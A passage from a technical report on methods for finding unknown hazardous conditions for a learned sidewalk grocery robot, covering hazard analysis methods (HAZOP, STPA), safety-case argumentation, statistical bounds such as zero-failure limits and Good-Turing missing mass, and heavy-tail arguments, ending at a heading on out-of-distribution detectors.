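Here $v$ is the speed, $\rho$ the response time, $a$ the highest acceleration during that time and $b$ the braking deceleration. With their values of 50 km/h, 1 second, 2 m/s² and 5 m/s², the distance is about 40 metres. If wet asphalt reduced the deceleration to 3 m/s² (an illustrative figure), the robot would need about 57 metres to stop and could hit the obstacle.

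Analysts using this method take each new entry from the catalogue, so they cannot find a condition that the catalogue lacks. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues also add only one condition at a time in their first pass, which makes causes easier to identify but leaves out all combinations of conditions.

### Guide words

In a hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), analysts combine each intended behaviour of a machine with guide words such as "no", "more" and "less", and consider whether the result could be hazardous. Czarnecki and Kuwajima apply this method to a car that brakes for a stationary vehicle ahead. With "no" or "less" braking, the car hits that vehicle, and with "more" braking, it slows so sharply that another car may hit it from behind.

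The grocery robot is meant to drive across the road at a marked crossing. Applying the guide word "no" to this behaviour gives a robot standing still in the roadway. The delivery robot destroyed by a train in Miami had stood still on railway tracks. Analysts can list such a deviation without knowing what would cause it. This is an advantage because a small robot can go wrong in relatively few ways, such as moving too fast or in the wrong direction, while there is no natural limit to the things it might meet in a street.

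Guide words lead analysts to deviations but not to their causes. "Less braking than intended" could result from wet leaves, worn brakes or many other causes, which the analysts still have to think of themselves. HAZOP also depends on a description of the intended behaviour. If nobody has specified what the robot should do at a police cordon, the analysts have nothing to combine the guide words with.

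### From unsafe commands to their causes

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) gives analysts a route from a hazard back to its causes. It treats accidents as failures of control, which can occur even when each component works as designed. Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023), in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, add a final step for triggering conditions. Applied to the grocery robot, their version runs as follows:

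1. **Losses and hazards.** The loss is an injury to a pedestrian, and the hazard is that the robot comes too close to one.
2. **Control structure.** The analysts draw who or what commands what. The policy sends speeds to the wheels, sensors report back, and a remote operator can order a stop.
3. **Unsafe control actions.** For each command, they consider what happens if it is missing, wrong, mistimed, or too long or short. One result is that the policy stops braking too soon while a pedestrian stands ahead.
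4. **Loss scenarios.** They look for causes in the control structure. The policy may stop braking because its speed estimate is too low.
5. **Triggering conditions.** Sliding wheels produce such an estimate, so the analysts look for slippery things in a street, such as ice, spilled oil and wet leaves.

Analysts using STPA could therefore identify wet leaves as a relevant condition in June, months before the leaves fall. They still need to know that streets can have leaves on them, but "what could make the wheels slide?" is a much easier question than "what have we forgotten?"

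Graubohm and colleagues tried the method on a driverless car with a single hazard, getting too close to pedestrians. They considered two behaviours: failing to stop for a person in the lane, and steering out of the lane towards one. These led to 14 unsafe control actions, and they set aside the two that involved errors by a remote human driver. The other 12 produced 103 loss scenarios. Removing causes outside SOTIF, mainly hardware and communication faults, left 55. They linked these to 18 triggering conditions, such as a low sun that blinds the sensors, and some conditions applied to more than 40 scenarios. They limited themselves to 18 to cover the main dimensions, so the number doesn't show how many a full analysis would find.

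The trial also showed that STPA does little to identify hazards, which it takes as an input. If the analysts overlook a hazardous behaviour, they also miss the unsafe commands, loss scenarios and triggering conditions they would have derived from it. Graubohm and colleagues reject a criticism that the method is random brainstorming, because each step directs the search to a specific cause. They concede that it is still hard to check whether an analysis was thorough.

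Step 4 is also harder for a learned controller. Engineers can read a hand-written control algorithm to see which inputs would make it choose the wrong action, but they cannot learn this by reading a policy's weights. STPA is therefore better at finding conditions that corrupt the policy's inputs or the execution of its commands than conditions in which the policy picks the wrong action on correct sensor readings.

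### How long an error can last

Many errors do no harm because they end quickly. Czarnecki and Kuwajima's STEAM model adds the size and timing of errors to the standard's chain of causes, and their MoSAFE method calculates which error patterns are dangerous.

In Czarnecki and Kuwajima's example, a car travelling at 15 m/s brakes gently, at 1 m/s², to stop five metres behind a stationary vehicle. If something interrupts the braking, the car can compensate by braking harder, up to 8 m/s². Interruptions that total less than 1.97 seconds cannot cause a collision. Czarnecki and Kuwajima then work backwards through the car's components. With ten camera frames per second and a scenario of at most 15 seconds, they conclude that fewer than 19 missed detections in 150 frames cannot cause a crash by interrupting the braking. The calculation leaves out reaction delays and assumes perfect measurements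 of speed and distance whenever the object is detected.

A simpler version works for the grocery robot. On dry brick, it decelerates at 1.5 m/s², so from a speed of 1.5 m/s it stops in 0.75 metres. If a pedestrian stands three metres ahead, the robot can start braking up to 1.5 seconds late, which allows 15 wrong actions in a row at ten actions per second. On fallen leaves that reduce the deceleration to 0.5 m/s², the stopping distance is 2.25 metres and the robot can take only five wrong actions before it must brake. Ten wrong actions in a row would therefore be harmless on dry brick but could injure the pedestrian on leaves.

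STEAM also separates conditions that affect what the system senses from conditions that affect whether its behaviour leads to harm. Low road friction, for example, can make a late stop fatal without changing the camera image. STEAM requires triggering conditions to affect the system's inputs, so it doesn't count slippery ground as one, although Expósito Jiménez and colleagues do. The distinction prompts analysts to look for dangers that a monitor reading the same sensors would miss.

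The backward calculation requires components whose behaviour engineers can write down. In the example, the driving policy is a formula, and the object detector is the learned part. Czarnecki and Kuwajima propose estimating the detector's error rates from tests, with the test conditions divided into categories using existing lists of road features. The grocery robot's policy is itself learned, so the calculation stops at the policy's output. It gives the tolerable number of wrong actions but not the conditions that would produce them. A condition missing from the lists would also have no test category of its own.

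### Letting data point to a missing condition

Analysts can also start from cases that their current explanation fits poorly. In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023) tested this on a lidar system that sometimes failed to detect vehicles. Experts first drew a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables influence which, with a probability table for each variable. They linked missed detections to occlusion, reflection and truncation (an object partly outside the field of view). In the network, weather, road condition and lighting affected detection through reflection.

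Adee and colleagues estimated the probabilities from a random 80% of the data. If $M[u]$ training records have the conditions $u$, and $M[u,x]$ of those also have the outcome $x$, then

$$\theta_{x|u}=\frac{M[u,x]}{M[u]}$$

They then tested the network on the other 20% of the records. The p-value of a test record is roughly the share of training records whose outcomes were at least as improbable under the network. A record is surprising if its p-value is below 5%. If more than 5% of the records in a scene are surprising, the scene is flagged for the experts, who try to name a condition that the network lacks. The new condition is added to the network, and the test is repeated. If fewer scenes are flagged, this suggests that the new condition helps to explain the data.

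The method flagged under 4% of the test scenes on average, few enough for people to examine. For missed detections, the experts looked at 62 flagged scenes and proposed a new condition in 33 of them. The candidates included traffic density, vehicle dimensions and cars loaded on a trailer. Adee and colleagues tested three for their effect on missed detections:

| Added condition | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
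|---|---|---|
| Traffic density | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Motorway or urban setting | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
| Vehicle activity (such as parked or moving) | +29.0% | Rejected |

Traffic density also reduced the number of scenes flagged for occlusion by 49.5%. The test of road setting was weak because the data contained 199,645 motorway points and only 863 urban ones.

Finding that traffic density matters for this network is useful, but it is hardly an unknown unknown, since ODDs routinely list traffic. Cars on a trailer are closer to being one, but Adee and colleagues could not test them because the data had no label for them. In the 29 scenes where the experts saw nothing new, the cause could have been chance or a condition they failed to recognise. Adee and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and think it is still difficult to argue for completeness.

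The grocery robot's October logs might reveal the problem with leaves, if they recorded stopping distances that the listed conditions could not explain. The method can therefore find conditions that nobody named in advance, but only after the machine has operated under them and only if they affect the recorded data.

### What scenario generators add

Computers can try far more scenarios than people can discuss. Birkemeyer and colleagues derived two needs from ISO 21448 and reviewed whether existing scenario generators meet them. The generators should cover the ODD together with foreseeable misuse, and reduce the set of unknown hazardous scenarios. From 892 search results, they kept 159 relevant articles published before 2023.

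Each of the main techniques had a different weakness. Data-driven generators produce realistic scenarios but depend on what the data contains. Optimisation searches for scenarios that make a particular system fail, and can get stuck around one type of failure. Combinational generators explore more widely by assembling scenarios from parts, but don't aim at hazards. Experts usually write scenarios for known hazards, and the work doesn't scale. No automated approach covered everything a real road might contain, and the missing elements included gravel, snow, motorbikes and a broken bulb in a traffic light.

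Birkemeyer and colleagues conclude that scenarios from existing techniques do not meet the standard's requirements, and recommend combining techniques. They relied on expert judgement to decide which scenarios were hazardous, because no measurable definition of "hazardous" exists. They also judge coverage against the whole real world, which is a demanding criterion, and accept that covering a limited ODD is possible.

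More recent tools still depend on a vocabulary. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a tool that writes each scenario as structured text, runs it in a 3D simulator and matches failures to triggering conditions such as clutter or a narrow passage. Because the tool describes the operating domain in a fixed set of symbols, engineers can trace each failure to a named condition. Such a generator is well suited to unseen combinations of named conditions. For the grocery robot, it could work through the 720 combinations overnight, but it could not produce wet leaves unless the symbols and the simulator's physics allowed for them.

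### How much does an analysis miss?

Several teams could measure this directly by analysing the same system independently and comparing their results. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) describes such a study but leaves it to others. It warns that analysts with different perspectives draw different control structures, and every later step of STPA depends on that structure.

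Some evidence suggests that the choice of method matters. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), people using STPA were on average 12% more effective than people using failure mode and effects analysis, which examines how each part can fail, and 21% more effective than people using fault trees, which trace an accident back to its causes. STPA also took 22 minutes longer than failure mode analysis. The participants had little or no experience with the method they used, and the results rank the methods without showing how many hazards were missed by all of them.

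Two engineers at Google applied STPA part-time for five months to the reliability of a service. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), they found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The paper argues that developers need a systematic method to be highly certain that they have missed nothing significant. This is plausible, but it does not show that using such a method is enough for that certainty.

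Language models can now write much of a hazard analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha et al., 2026) describes an STPA tool that creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and one of four types of unsafe action. The model must fill each slot or explain why the combination doesn't apply. A robot with three controllers that each issue two commands would get $3 \times 2 \times 4 = 24$ slots. This prevents the model from skipping a combination. However, the model writes the losses, hazards and control structure freely, so an omission there has the same effect as in a human analysis.

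Tetteh and colleagues also measured how much of a fixed list models could recover. They used STPA to derive 29 safety principles for AI-assisted analysis tools, then had models analyse the design of the team's own tool. A strong pair of models recovered 26 of the principles and a weaker pair recovered 15. However, the list came from the same kind of analysis that the models performed, so a hazard missing from both the list and the models' output would not count as missed. Comparing two analyses is also difficult. An early version of the tool reported complete disagreement when models gave the same controllers different names, and matching entries by shared words found 43 to 61 percentage points less agreement than matching them by meaning.

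### Removing listed doubts

A safety case needs to explain why these searches justify confidence in the system. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein proposed eliminative argumentation, in which confidence grows as engineers remove reasons for doubt, called defeaters. A defeater can attack a claim, the evidence for it or the step from the evidence to the claim. If the claim is that the robot rarely injures pedestrians, defeaters of these three kinds could be, respectively, that it slides on wet timber, that the collision sensor was faulty during tests, and that tests in June are weak evidence of its safety in October. Engineers remove a defeater by showing that it is false or by changing the system so that it no longer applies.

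Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein write the result as $i|n$, meaning that $i$ of $n$ identified defeaters have been eliminated. This records progress through a list but measures safety poorly. A careless team that lists three defeaters and eliminates them all reaches $3|3$, while a careful team that eliminates 18 of 20 reaches only $18|20$, even though it may know far more about its robot.

A small calculation shows what the removals are worth. Let $L$ be the initial probability that at least one listed doubt is true, and $U$ the probability that the only true doubts are unlisted ones. If the engineers correctly show that every listed doubt is false, the probability that the claim holds becomes

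$$P=\frac{1-L-U}{1-L}$$

With $L=0.3$ and $U=0.1$, confidence rises from 0.6 to about 0.86. With the same $L$ but $U=0.4$, it rises from 0.3 to only 0.43. The engineers do the same work in both cases, and the results differ only because of the doubts they left off the list. Removing doubts always helps, but it justifies high confidence only if the list is nearly complete, which engineers cannot establish from the list itself.

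Defenders of the approach reasonably reply that no safety argument about an open environment is conclusive. They add that writing down doubts counters the tendency to collect only favourable evidence and gives reviewers something specific to challenge. Bloomfield and Rushby, who use defeaters in their own approach to safety cases, want the search to continue until no credible doubt remains that would change the decision. Engineers can also treat "the list is incomplete" as a defeater and answer it with evidence about the search, such as who took part and which methods they used.

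A safety case is easier to assess if it describes how the team searched for unknown conditions, but this evidence is easy to overrate. If several meetings add no new doubts to the list, the list may be almost complete, or the same people may have run out of ideas. Language models can produce more doubts with little effort, and *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) addresses how to assess their quality automatically, but checking the doubts on a list does not reveal which ones are missing.

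As a stronger test, the robot's developers could show their finished list of hazards to outsiders, such as street cleaners, wheelchair users and engineers from another company. If a street cleaner mentions wet leaves within a minute and they aren't on the list, the list was a poor guide to the street's hazards. If nobody adds anything, the developers should be more confident that the list is complete. How much more depends on how likely these people were to notice a missing hazard.

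## Statistical bounds on conditions not yet seen

Analysts cannot tell from a list of hazards how many are missing. But they can use a record of past operation to calculate how often failures or operating conditions absent from that record could still occur, even if nobody can name them. Both calculations require the record to be a fair sample of future use.

### Trips without a failure

Suppose the grocery robot injures somebody on a fraction $p$ of its trips, and that what happens on one trip does not affect the next. The chance that $n$ trips all pass without an injury is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

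$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 10,000 trips without an injury, the 95% upper limit on the injury rate is about 0.03% per trip. A fleet that makes 10,000 trips a week could therefore still injure about three people a week. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, 10,000 trips without an injury would occur less than 5% of the time.

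The same reasoning applies to operating hours. With a constant failure rate $\lambda$, the chance of no failure in $t$ hours is $e^{-\lambda t}$, so $t$ failure-free hours give a 95% upper confidence limit on $\lambda$ of about $3/t$. To claim a failure rate of at most one per $10^8$ hours, an operator needs about $3 \times 10^8$ failure-free hours. With continuous operation and no software changes, this would take one robot about 34,000 years, or a thousand robots about 34 years.

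Two papers from 1993 made this limit well known among software engineers. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, considers an aircraft system with a permitted failure probability of $10^{-9}$ over a ten-hour flight, which implies a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. Testers would expect to wait over 1.1 million years to see a single unit fail, or 114 years to see the first failure among 10,000 units.

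Developers normally repair faults as they find them, so Butler and Finelli also extrapolated the improvement from repairs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after one repair to 0.08% after six. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Such testing is practical only for very slow systems. If a program receives one input a month and testers can check an input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time is 16 days. The robot chooses ten actions a second, so its developers could speed up testing only in a simulator, which they would then have to show is accurate.

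Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a prior belief and updates it with evidence. An observer who starts in a particular kind of complete ignorance and then sees $t_0$ hours without failure should give the next $t$ hours a probability of

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

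of passing without one. A clean thousand hours therefore supports only even odds on the next thousand. If the requirement is a median of a million hours to the next failure and testing lasts a thousand, the observer must essentially believe in the million hours before testing starts.

Littlewood and Strigini also point out that a product's reliability is specific to the environment it operates in. They knew of no way to test software in one environment and predict its reliability in another. The grocery robot's safety case therefore needs a separate argument for using a failure-free record from one district as evidence about another.

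### What prior knowledge can contribute

Strong prior beliefs can reduce the amount of testing needed if they have a scientific basis. An assessor can rarely justify a complete probability distribution for a failure rate, but may be able to justify one point on it, such as 90% confidence that the rate is below some value. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) examines claims based on this kind of partial expert judgement. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extends the approach, called conservative Bayesian inference, to automated vehicles.

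Their assessor believes with probability $\theta$ that the failure rate per mile is no higher than an engineering goal $\epsilon$. Infinitely many prior distributions fit this belief, and the method uses whichever gives the least confidence in the claim. For a claim that the rate is at most $p$, with $p$ above $\epsilon$, the worst prior puts probability $\theta$ exactly at $\epsilon$ and the rest just above $p$, where a clean record counts least against it. After $n$ miles without failure, the confidence in the claim is then

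$$C=\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

Zhao and colleagues applied this to the claim that a vehicle causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers in the United States, who caused 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. The classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a death for 95% confidence. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the vehicle is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million.

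The whole saving comes from the prior belief, so the safety case has to defend that belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a simple safety subsystem that works without machine learning and can be verified by established methods. On the robot, this might be a bumper switch that cuts power to the wheels. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also concludes that the method could make testing feasible if confidence is already fairly high. But no number of clean miles can support a claim stricter than the goal $\epsilon$, because the assessor has stated no belief about rates below it.

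The method also requires many more miles after an accident. After one death, supporting a claim of 4.12 deaths per billion miles takes 3.88 billion miles even with the 90% belief, compared with 1.15 billion for a Bayesian who starts with all rates equally likely. Modest claims are more feasible. If the operator of a slow vehicle starts with 90% confidence that it meets a goal of one failure in 10,000 miles, the operator could claim at most one failure in 1,000 miles after driving fewer than 1,000 miles without a failure. The classical method would require about 3,000.

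Zhao and colleagues also allow the context to change. Suppose the vehicle has driven 69 million clean miles in one city, enough for the human-level claim there, and its owner wants to make the same claim in another. If the assessor is certain that the new city is no more dangerous, the vehicle needs no more miles there. If the assessor is 99% confident of this, it needs about 19 million more clean miles in the new city, and at 80% confidence it needs about 170 million.

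That last figure exceeds the 69 million needed in the original city. The assessor was confident of the vehicle's safety there but is less confident about how the two cities compare. Zhao and colleagues mention using summer tests to predict winter failures as a similar case. The robot's operator, who tested in June, would have to state how confident anyone should be that October is no worse.

### Estimating the share of unfamiliar conditions

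Failure counts do not show whether the robot has met most of the conditions in its district. To assess this, the operator can sort trips into condition types and estimate the missing mass, the total probability of all types not yet in the record.

According to McAllester and Schapire's *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, Alan Turing developed the standard estimate during the war while working to break the German navy's Enigma cipher. The machine's users picked three-letter sequences from a book and tended to reuse some of them, perhaps because the book fell open at a creased page. Turing wanted to estimate the probability that the current sequence had been used before. I. J. Good, who worked with him, published the analysis in 1953.

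Let type $i$ have an unknown probability $p_i$ on each trip. It stays unseen through $n$ independent trips with probability $(1-p_i)^n$, so the expected missing mass is

$$\mathbb{E}[m]=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n$$

Now let $N_1$ be the number of types seen exactly once. Type $i$ turns up exactly once with probability $np_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$. Adding these probabilities and dividing by $n$ gives

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[N_1]}{n}=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$$

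The two sums differ only by a factor of $1-p_i$ in each term. For a rare type this factor is almost 1, and common types add almost nothing to either sum. The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is therefore $N_1/n$. On average it is too high by at most $1/n$.

Informally, this works because the next trip relates to the recorded trips in nearly the same way that a trip removed at random relates to the rest of the record. The chance that the removed trip's type appears nowhere else in the record is exactly $N_1/n$, so $N_1/n$ also estimates the chance that the next trip's type is new.

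Suppose the robot's fleet makes 10,000 trips during the three weeks of street tests in June. The operator classifies each trip by the surface, weather, light, foot traffic and slope on its busiest stretch. If 120 types appear exactly once, then

$$\frac{N_1}{n}=\frac{120}{10{,}000}=1.2\%$$

About one trip in 83 should meet a type that is not in the record.

A manager dislikes this figure, so the operator combines the slope bands, treats brick and concrete as one surface, and merges drizzle with heavy rain. Only five types then appear exactly once, and the estimate falls to 0.05%. A trip over wet brick on a steep slope is as likely and as dangerous as before, but it now counts as familiar because the robot has crossed wet concrete on flat ground.

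The estimate can take almost any value from zero to 100%, depending on how the analysts define the types. If all trips count as one type, it is zero. If the description of each trip includes the position of every pedestrian, no two trips are alike and the estimate is 100%. A safety case that quotes a missing mass therefore has to state how the analysts defined the types, and they should preferably define them before seeing the counts.

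### How uncertain the estimate is

The estimate itself varies by chance, and McAllester and Schapire give an upper limit that holds whatever the underlying probabilities are. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$m \le \frac{N_1}{n}+\left(2\sqrt{2}+\sqrt{3}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\delta)}{n}}$$

For 10,000 trips and 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05 and the added term is

$$4.56 \times \sqrt{\frac{\ln 60}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.092$$

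The limit is therefore about 10.4% for the detailed types and 9.3% for the merged ones. Merging the types made the estimate 24 times smaller but barely changes what the operator can guarantee. Reducing the added term to 0.1 percentage points would take about 85 million trips.

The true missing mass is usually much closer to the estimate than this limit suggests, because the limit allows for every possible distribution and for bad luck. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the average squared error of the Good-Turing estimate is about $0.61/n$ under the least favourable distribution. With 10,000 trips, the typical error in that worst case is about 0.8 percentage points, which is tolerable for an estimate of 1.2% but far larger than an estimate of 0.05%. A different estimator would not help much, because the same paper proves that every estimator has a worst-case average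 squared error of at least $4/(27n)$, or a typical error of about 0.4 points here.

### Combining failures with unfamiliar conditions

A trip belongs either to a type in the record, with probability $1-m$, or to an unseen type, with probability $m$. Let $q$ be the chance of failure on a trip of a seen type. If nothing is known about the robot's behaviour in unseen types, the cautious assumption is that it always fails in them, which gives

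$$P(\text{failure}) \le q(1-m)+m$$

For the 10,000 street trips, the combined bound is looser than the zero-failure bound alone. If none of the trips injured anyone, the zero-failure bound limits the overall rate to 0.03%, while the combined bound is at least 1.2%. The 0.03% limit already covers trips of unseen types, because the 10,000 trips were a random sample of all trips.

The combined bound helps when evidence about the types already seen comes from somewhere other than the street. For example, the operator might record conditions on the street and then have the developers test every recorded type many thousands of times on a track or in a simulator. When the developers retrain the policy, they can no longer simply count the old policy's failure-free trips, but they can still use the record of street conditions if the robot takes the same routes at the same times.

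Suppose the target is one injury in a million trips, and these tests limit $q$ to one in two million. A missing mass of 1.2% would give a bound 12,000 times the target. To meet the target, $m$ must be no more than one in two million. With McAllester and Schapire's limit, the added term alone would fall to that level only after about 340 trillion trips. If $q$ and $m$ are both 95% limits, the combined figure has only 90% confidence, because either could be wrong.

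The alternative is to show by other means that the robot is fairly safe in unseen types. If its chance of failure there is at most $u$, the bound becomes $q(1-m)+um$. With $m$ at 1.2%, the robot meets the target if $u$ is below about one in 24,000. The developers cannot assume that $u$ is close to $q$. Roos, Grünwald and colleagues found that a classifier's error on cases absent from its training data may differ greatly from its measured error, even with large samples. Evidence about $u$ has to come from something that doesn't depend on the conditions being familiar, such as a robot too light and slow to injure most people it hits, or a monitor that recognises unfamiliar conditions and stops the robot somewhere safe.

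### Blind-spot mass

One trip over wet timber takes that condition out of the missing mass, but it hardly shows that the robot can handle wet timber. In April 2026, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, proposed a measure that requires more examples. For a threshold $\tau$, it is the total probability of all types seen fewer than $\tau$ times:

$$B_n(\tau)=\sum_{x\,:\,N_n(x)<\tau}P(x)$$

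Here $P(x)$ is the probability of type $x$, and $N_n(x)$ is the number of times it appears in $n$ samples. With $\tau=1$, this is the missing mass. Pal and colleagues also propose weighting each type by the harm a mistake would cause, so a rare type in which people get hurt can count for more than a common harmless one.

They measured blind-spot mass in two sets of recordings from body-worn motion sensors. One contained 1,674 short windows covering 12 activities, and the other contained 1,533 windows covering 14 activities by two people. In the second set, they first defined types by activity alone. Adding the tilt of the sensor raised the number of types to 44, and adding the intensity of movement raised it to 78. Blind-spot mass increased with each refinement, although the data stayed the same. They point out that merging types can only lower blind-spot mass, so the value from a coarse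 description is a lower bound on the value from a finer one.

Pal and colleagues base their main result on the first set, divided into still finer types, and on 275 hospital admissions classified by diagnosis code. With a threshold of five, blind-spot mass was 0.949 in both. They take the agreement between such different fields as evidence that poor coverage is a general property of deployed machine learning.

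This is a stronger claim than the data support. With 275 admissions, at most 55 codes could have five examples each, so a high figure was almost certain for any detailed coding scheme. The figure for the motion data depends on how finely the researchers divided tilt and intensity, and with a different division the two figures would not have matched.

The calculation also departs from the theory behind it. Pal and colleagues replace the unknown $P(x)$ with the observed frequency $N_n(x)/n$, which is zero for every type that never appeared. $B_n(1)$ is therefore always zero, although the Good-Turing estimate was designed to estimate that value from the data. The theory also assumes independent samples, but consecutive windows in the second set overlap by half. The study tested classifiers rather than controllers. It did not establish that a type with four examples is dangerous, and a model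 may do well on such a type if it resembles others.

The definition could still be useful in a safety case. The robot's operator could choose a threshold of, say, 20 trips, rank the types with fewer trips by probability and possible harm, and send the robot out to collect more data on the highest-ranked ones.

### What the bounds take for granted

All these calculations assume that future trips come from the same distribution as past ones. A larger sample from June would reduce the error in the June estimate but provide no information about October. The robot can also change the distribution, for instance if children learn that it stops whenever they jump in front of it.

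The sample must also represent real use. Tests that engineers choose for their difficulty, or to cover every pair of conditions, are often better at finding faults than random trips, but the $3/n$ rule does not apply to them. It is more tempting to bias the sample toward easy conditions. If an operator keeps the robots indoors in heavy rain during the trial but sends them out in it afterwards, the bound from a failure-free trial does not apply to the later service.

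Even random trips may carry less information than their number suggests, because they are not independent. All 10,000 trips took place on 21 days, and every robot out on the same afternoon met the same weather, so for hazards that depend on the weather, the effective sample is closer to 21 than to 10,000. If the days were independent, a kind of weather absent from all 21 could still occur on up to 13% of days.

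Estimates of missing mass and blind-spot mass also require dividing conditions into types that separate whatever matters to safety. If the types come from the attributes in the ODD, the estimate covers unseen combinations of those attributes. An unknown unknown that changes none of them, such as wet leaves on brick in June, adds nothing to the missing mass, however dangerous it is.

The main advantage of the zero-failure bound is that it does not require classifying conditions into types. If wet leaves were common during a representative trial, the trial included the risk of injury from them even if no one recorded them. The bound therefore covers unknown unknowns as long as they occur in the trial at their normal rate, but it is too weak to support strict targets.

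### The heavy-tail argument

Even if all these assumptions hold, testing and repairing may hardly improve safety. Koopman (2018) illustrates this with two imaginary vehicles. Each meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles on average and drives a billion test miles, so each meets about a thousand surprises.

| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
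| How often each kind occurs | Every 100 million miles | Every 100 billion miles |
| Kinds seen in a billion miles | All, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after repairs | Far more, with luck | 1.01 million |

In the column on the right, the developers fix about a thousand faults and make the vehicle 1% safer. Nearly all the danger comes from conditions so rare that no test is likely to include any particular one. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a summary of Koopman's position paper, concludes that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing might never make a vehicle acceptably safe. It adds that vehicles will have to cope with novelty and detect when they meet a surprise.

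The Good-Turing estimate can distinguish the two vehicles. It gives the probability that the next surprise will be of a new kind when it is applied to the thousand surprises instead of to all trips. For the first vehicle, almost every kind has recurred, so the estimate is close to zero. For the second, about 990 kinds appear exactly once, so the estimate is 99%. Developers can calculate this from a log of surprises, but they have to decide when two surprises are of the same kind, and a broad definition makes the tail look lighter.

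Koopman's figures are invented, and he puts a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide. Some evidence for such a tail comes from ordinary software. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. They also describe a command and control system that, after 40 failures, had been tested for 22 times its estimated mean time to failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. Testing finds the frequent faults early, so each later repair takes more testing and improves reliability less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and they see no way to gain confidence that it hasn't except a long run without failures.

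In a more recent essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman argues that much of the tail consists of unusual combinations of ordinary things. For example, a person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign is a pedestrian who may be about to cross, but a person holding a stop sign on a loose pole is probably a road worker, and the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign around. Any decent training set includes every object in both scenes. He thinks developers cannot collect all such cases, and that the practical question is whether they can catch enough to make the remaining risk tolerable.

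The argument applies most strongly to machines that operate everywhere. A robot confined to one district at walking pace meets fewer kinds of surprise, and most of them are less dangerous. Narrowing the ODD can therefore remove part of the tail of rare conditions, but only the part that someone can describe and exclude.

### Deploying without statistical proof

If testing before release cannot establish that a vehicle is safe enough, someone has to decide whether to release it anyway. A common criterion is that the vehicle should cause fewer deaths than comparable human drivers. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) accept this kind of criterion as the goal but argue that developers will not be highly confident of meeting it when they deploy.

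A hypothetical developer has 10 billion simulated miles, 100 million miles of recorded road data to build the simulations, and 10 million miles of road tests to check them. An event that occurs once per 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from the road data and a 90% chance of being absent from the road tests. If there were 50 kinds of event this rare, about 18 would be missing from the road data, and the vehicle would meet one of those 18 roughly every 5 million miles. Simulation does not solve this, because the simulator contains only what the developers knew to put in it. Applying ISO 21448 involves the same difficulty. If unknown hazardous scenarios have a heavy-tailed distribution, finding enough of them to be highly confident that the residual risk is acceptable may cost too much.

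Their proposed test for deployment has four parts:

- As much analysis, simulation and road testing as is practicable, with results that support an expectation of acceptable safety.
- Rigorous engineering, including established safety standards for the conventional software.
- Monitoring after release, with a response to every incident and near miss.
- A safety culture strong enough for the developer to act on bad news.

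The developer thus deploys with a reasonable expectation of safety and relies on service data to reduce the uncertainty. Near misses matter because they are usually much more common than injuries. If the grocery robot has 100 near misses for every injury, a dangerous condition may show up in the reports long before it hurts anyone.

Koopman and Wagner are candid about what testing can achieve, but their proposal replaces a number with a judgement. Nobody can calculate how much safety culture compensates for a billion miles of missing test driving, and a company under commercial pressure has reason to rate its own culture highly. Koopman and Wagner do not allow a developer to set low standards before release on the grounds that updates will fix the problems later. They also reject waiting for several fatal crashes before acting. Even so, pedestrians bear the risk while the uncertainty lasts,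 and most of them have not agreed to it.

Monitoring after release also depends on noticing what went wrong. If the robot slides past a pedestrian on wet leaves and its wheel sensors report a normal stop, the near miss goes unlogged unless the pedestrian complains.

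## How out-of-distribution detectors for reinforcement learning work

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is a run-time monitor that compares conditions in service with data from training. It computes an anomaly score from this comparison and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. For a learned controller, the data are usually transitions, each consisting of a state $s_t$, the action $a_t$ that the policy chose there, and the next state $s_{t+1}$. Some detectors use only the states and others use the whole transition, and this choice largely determines which changes they can detect.

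### Why control differs from image classification

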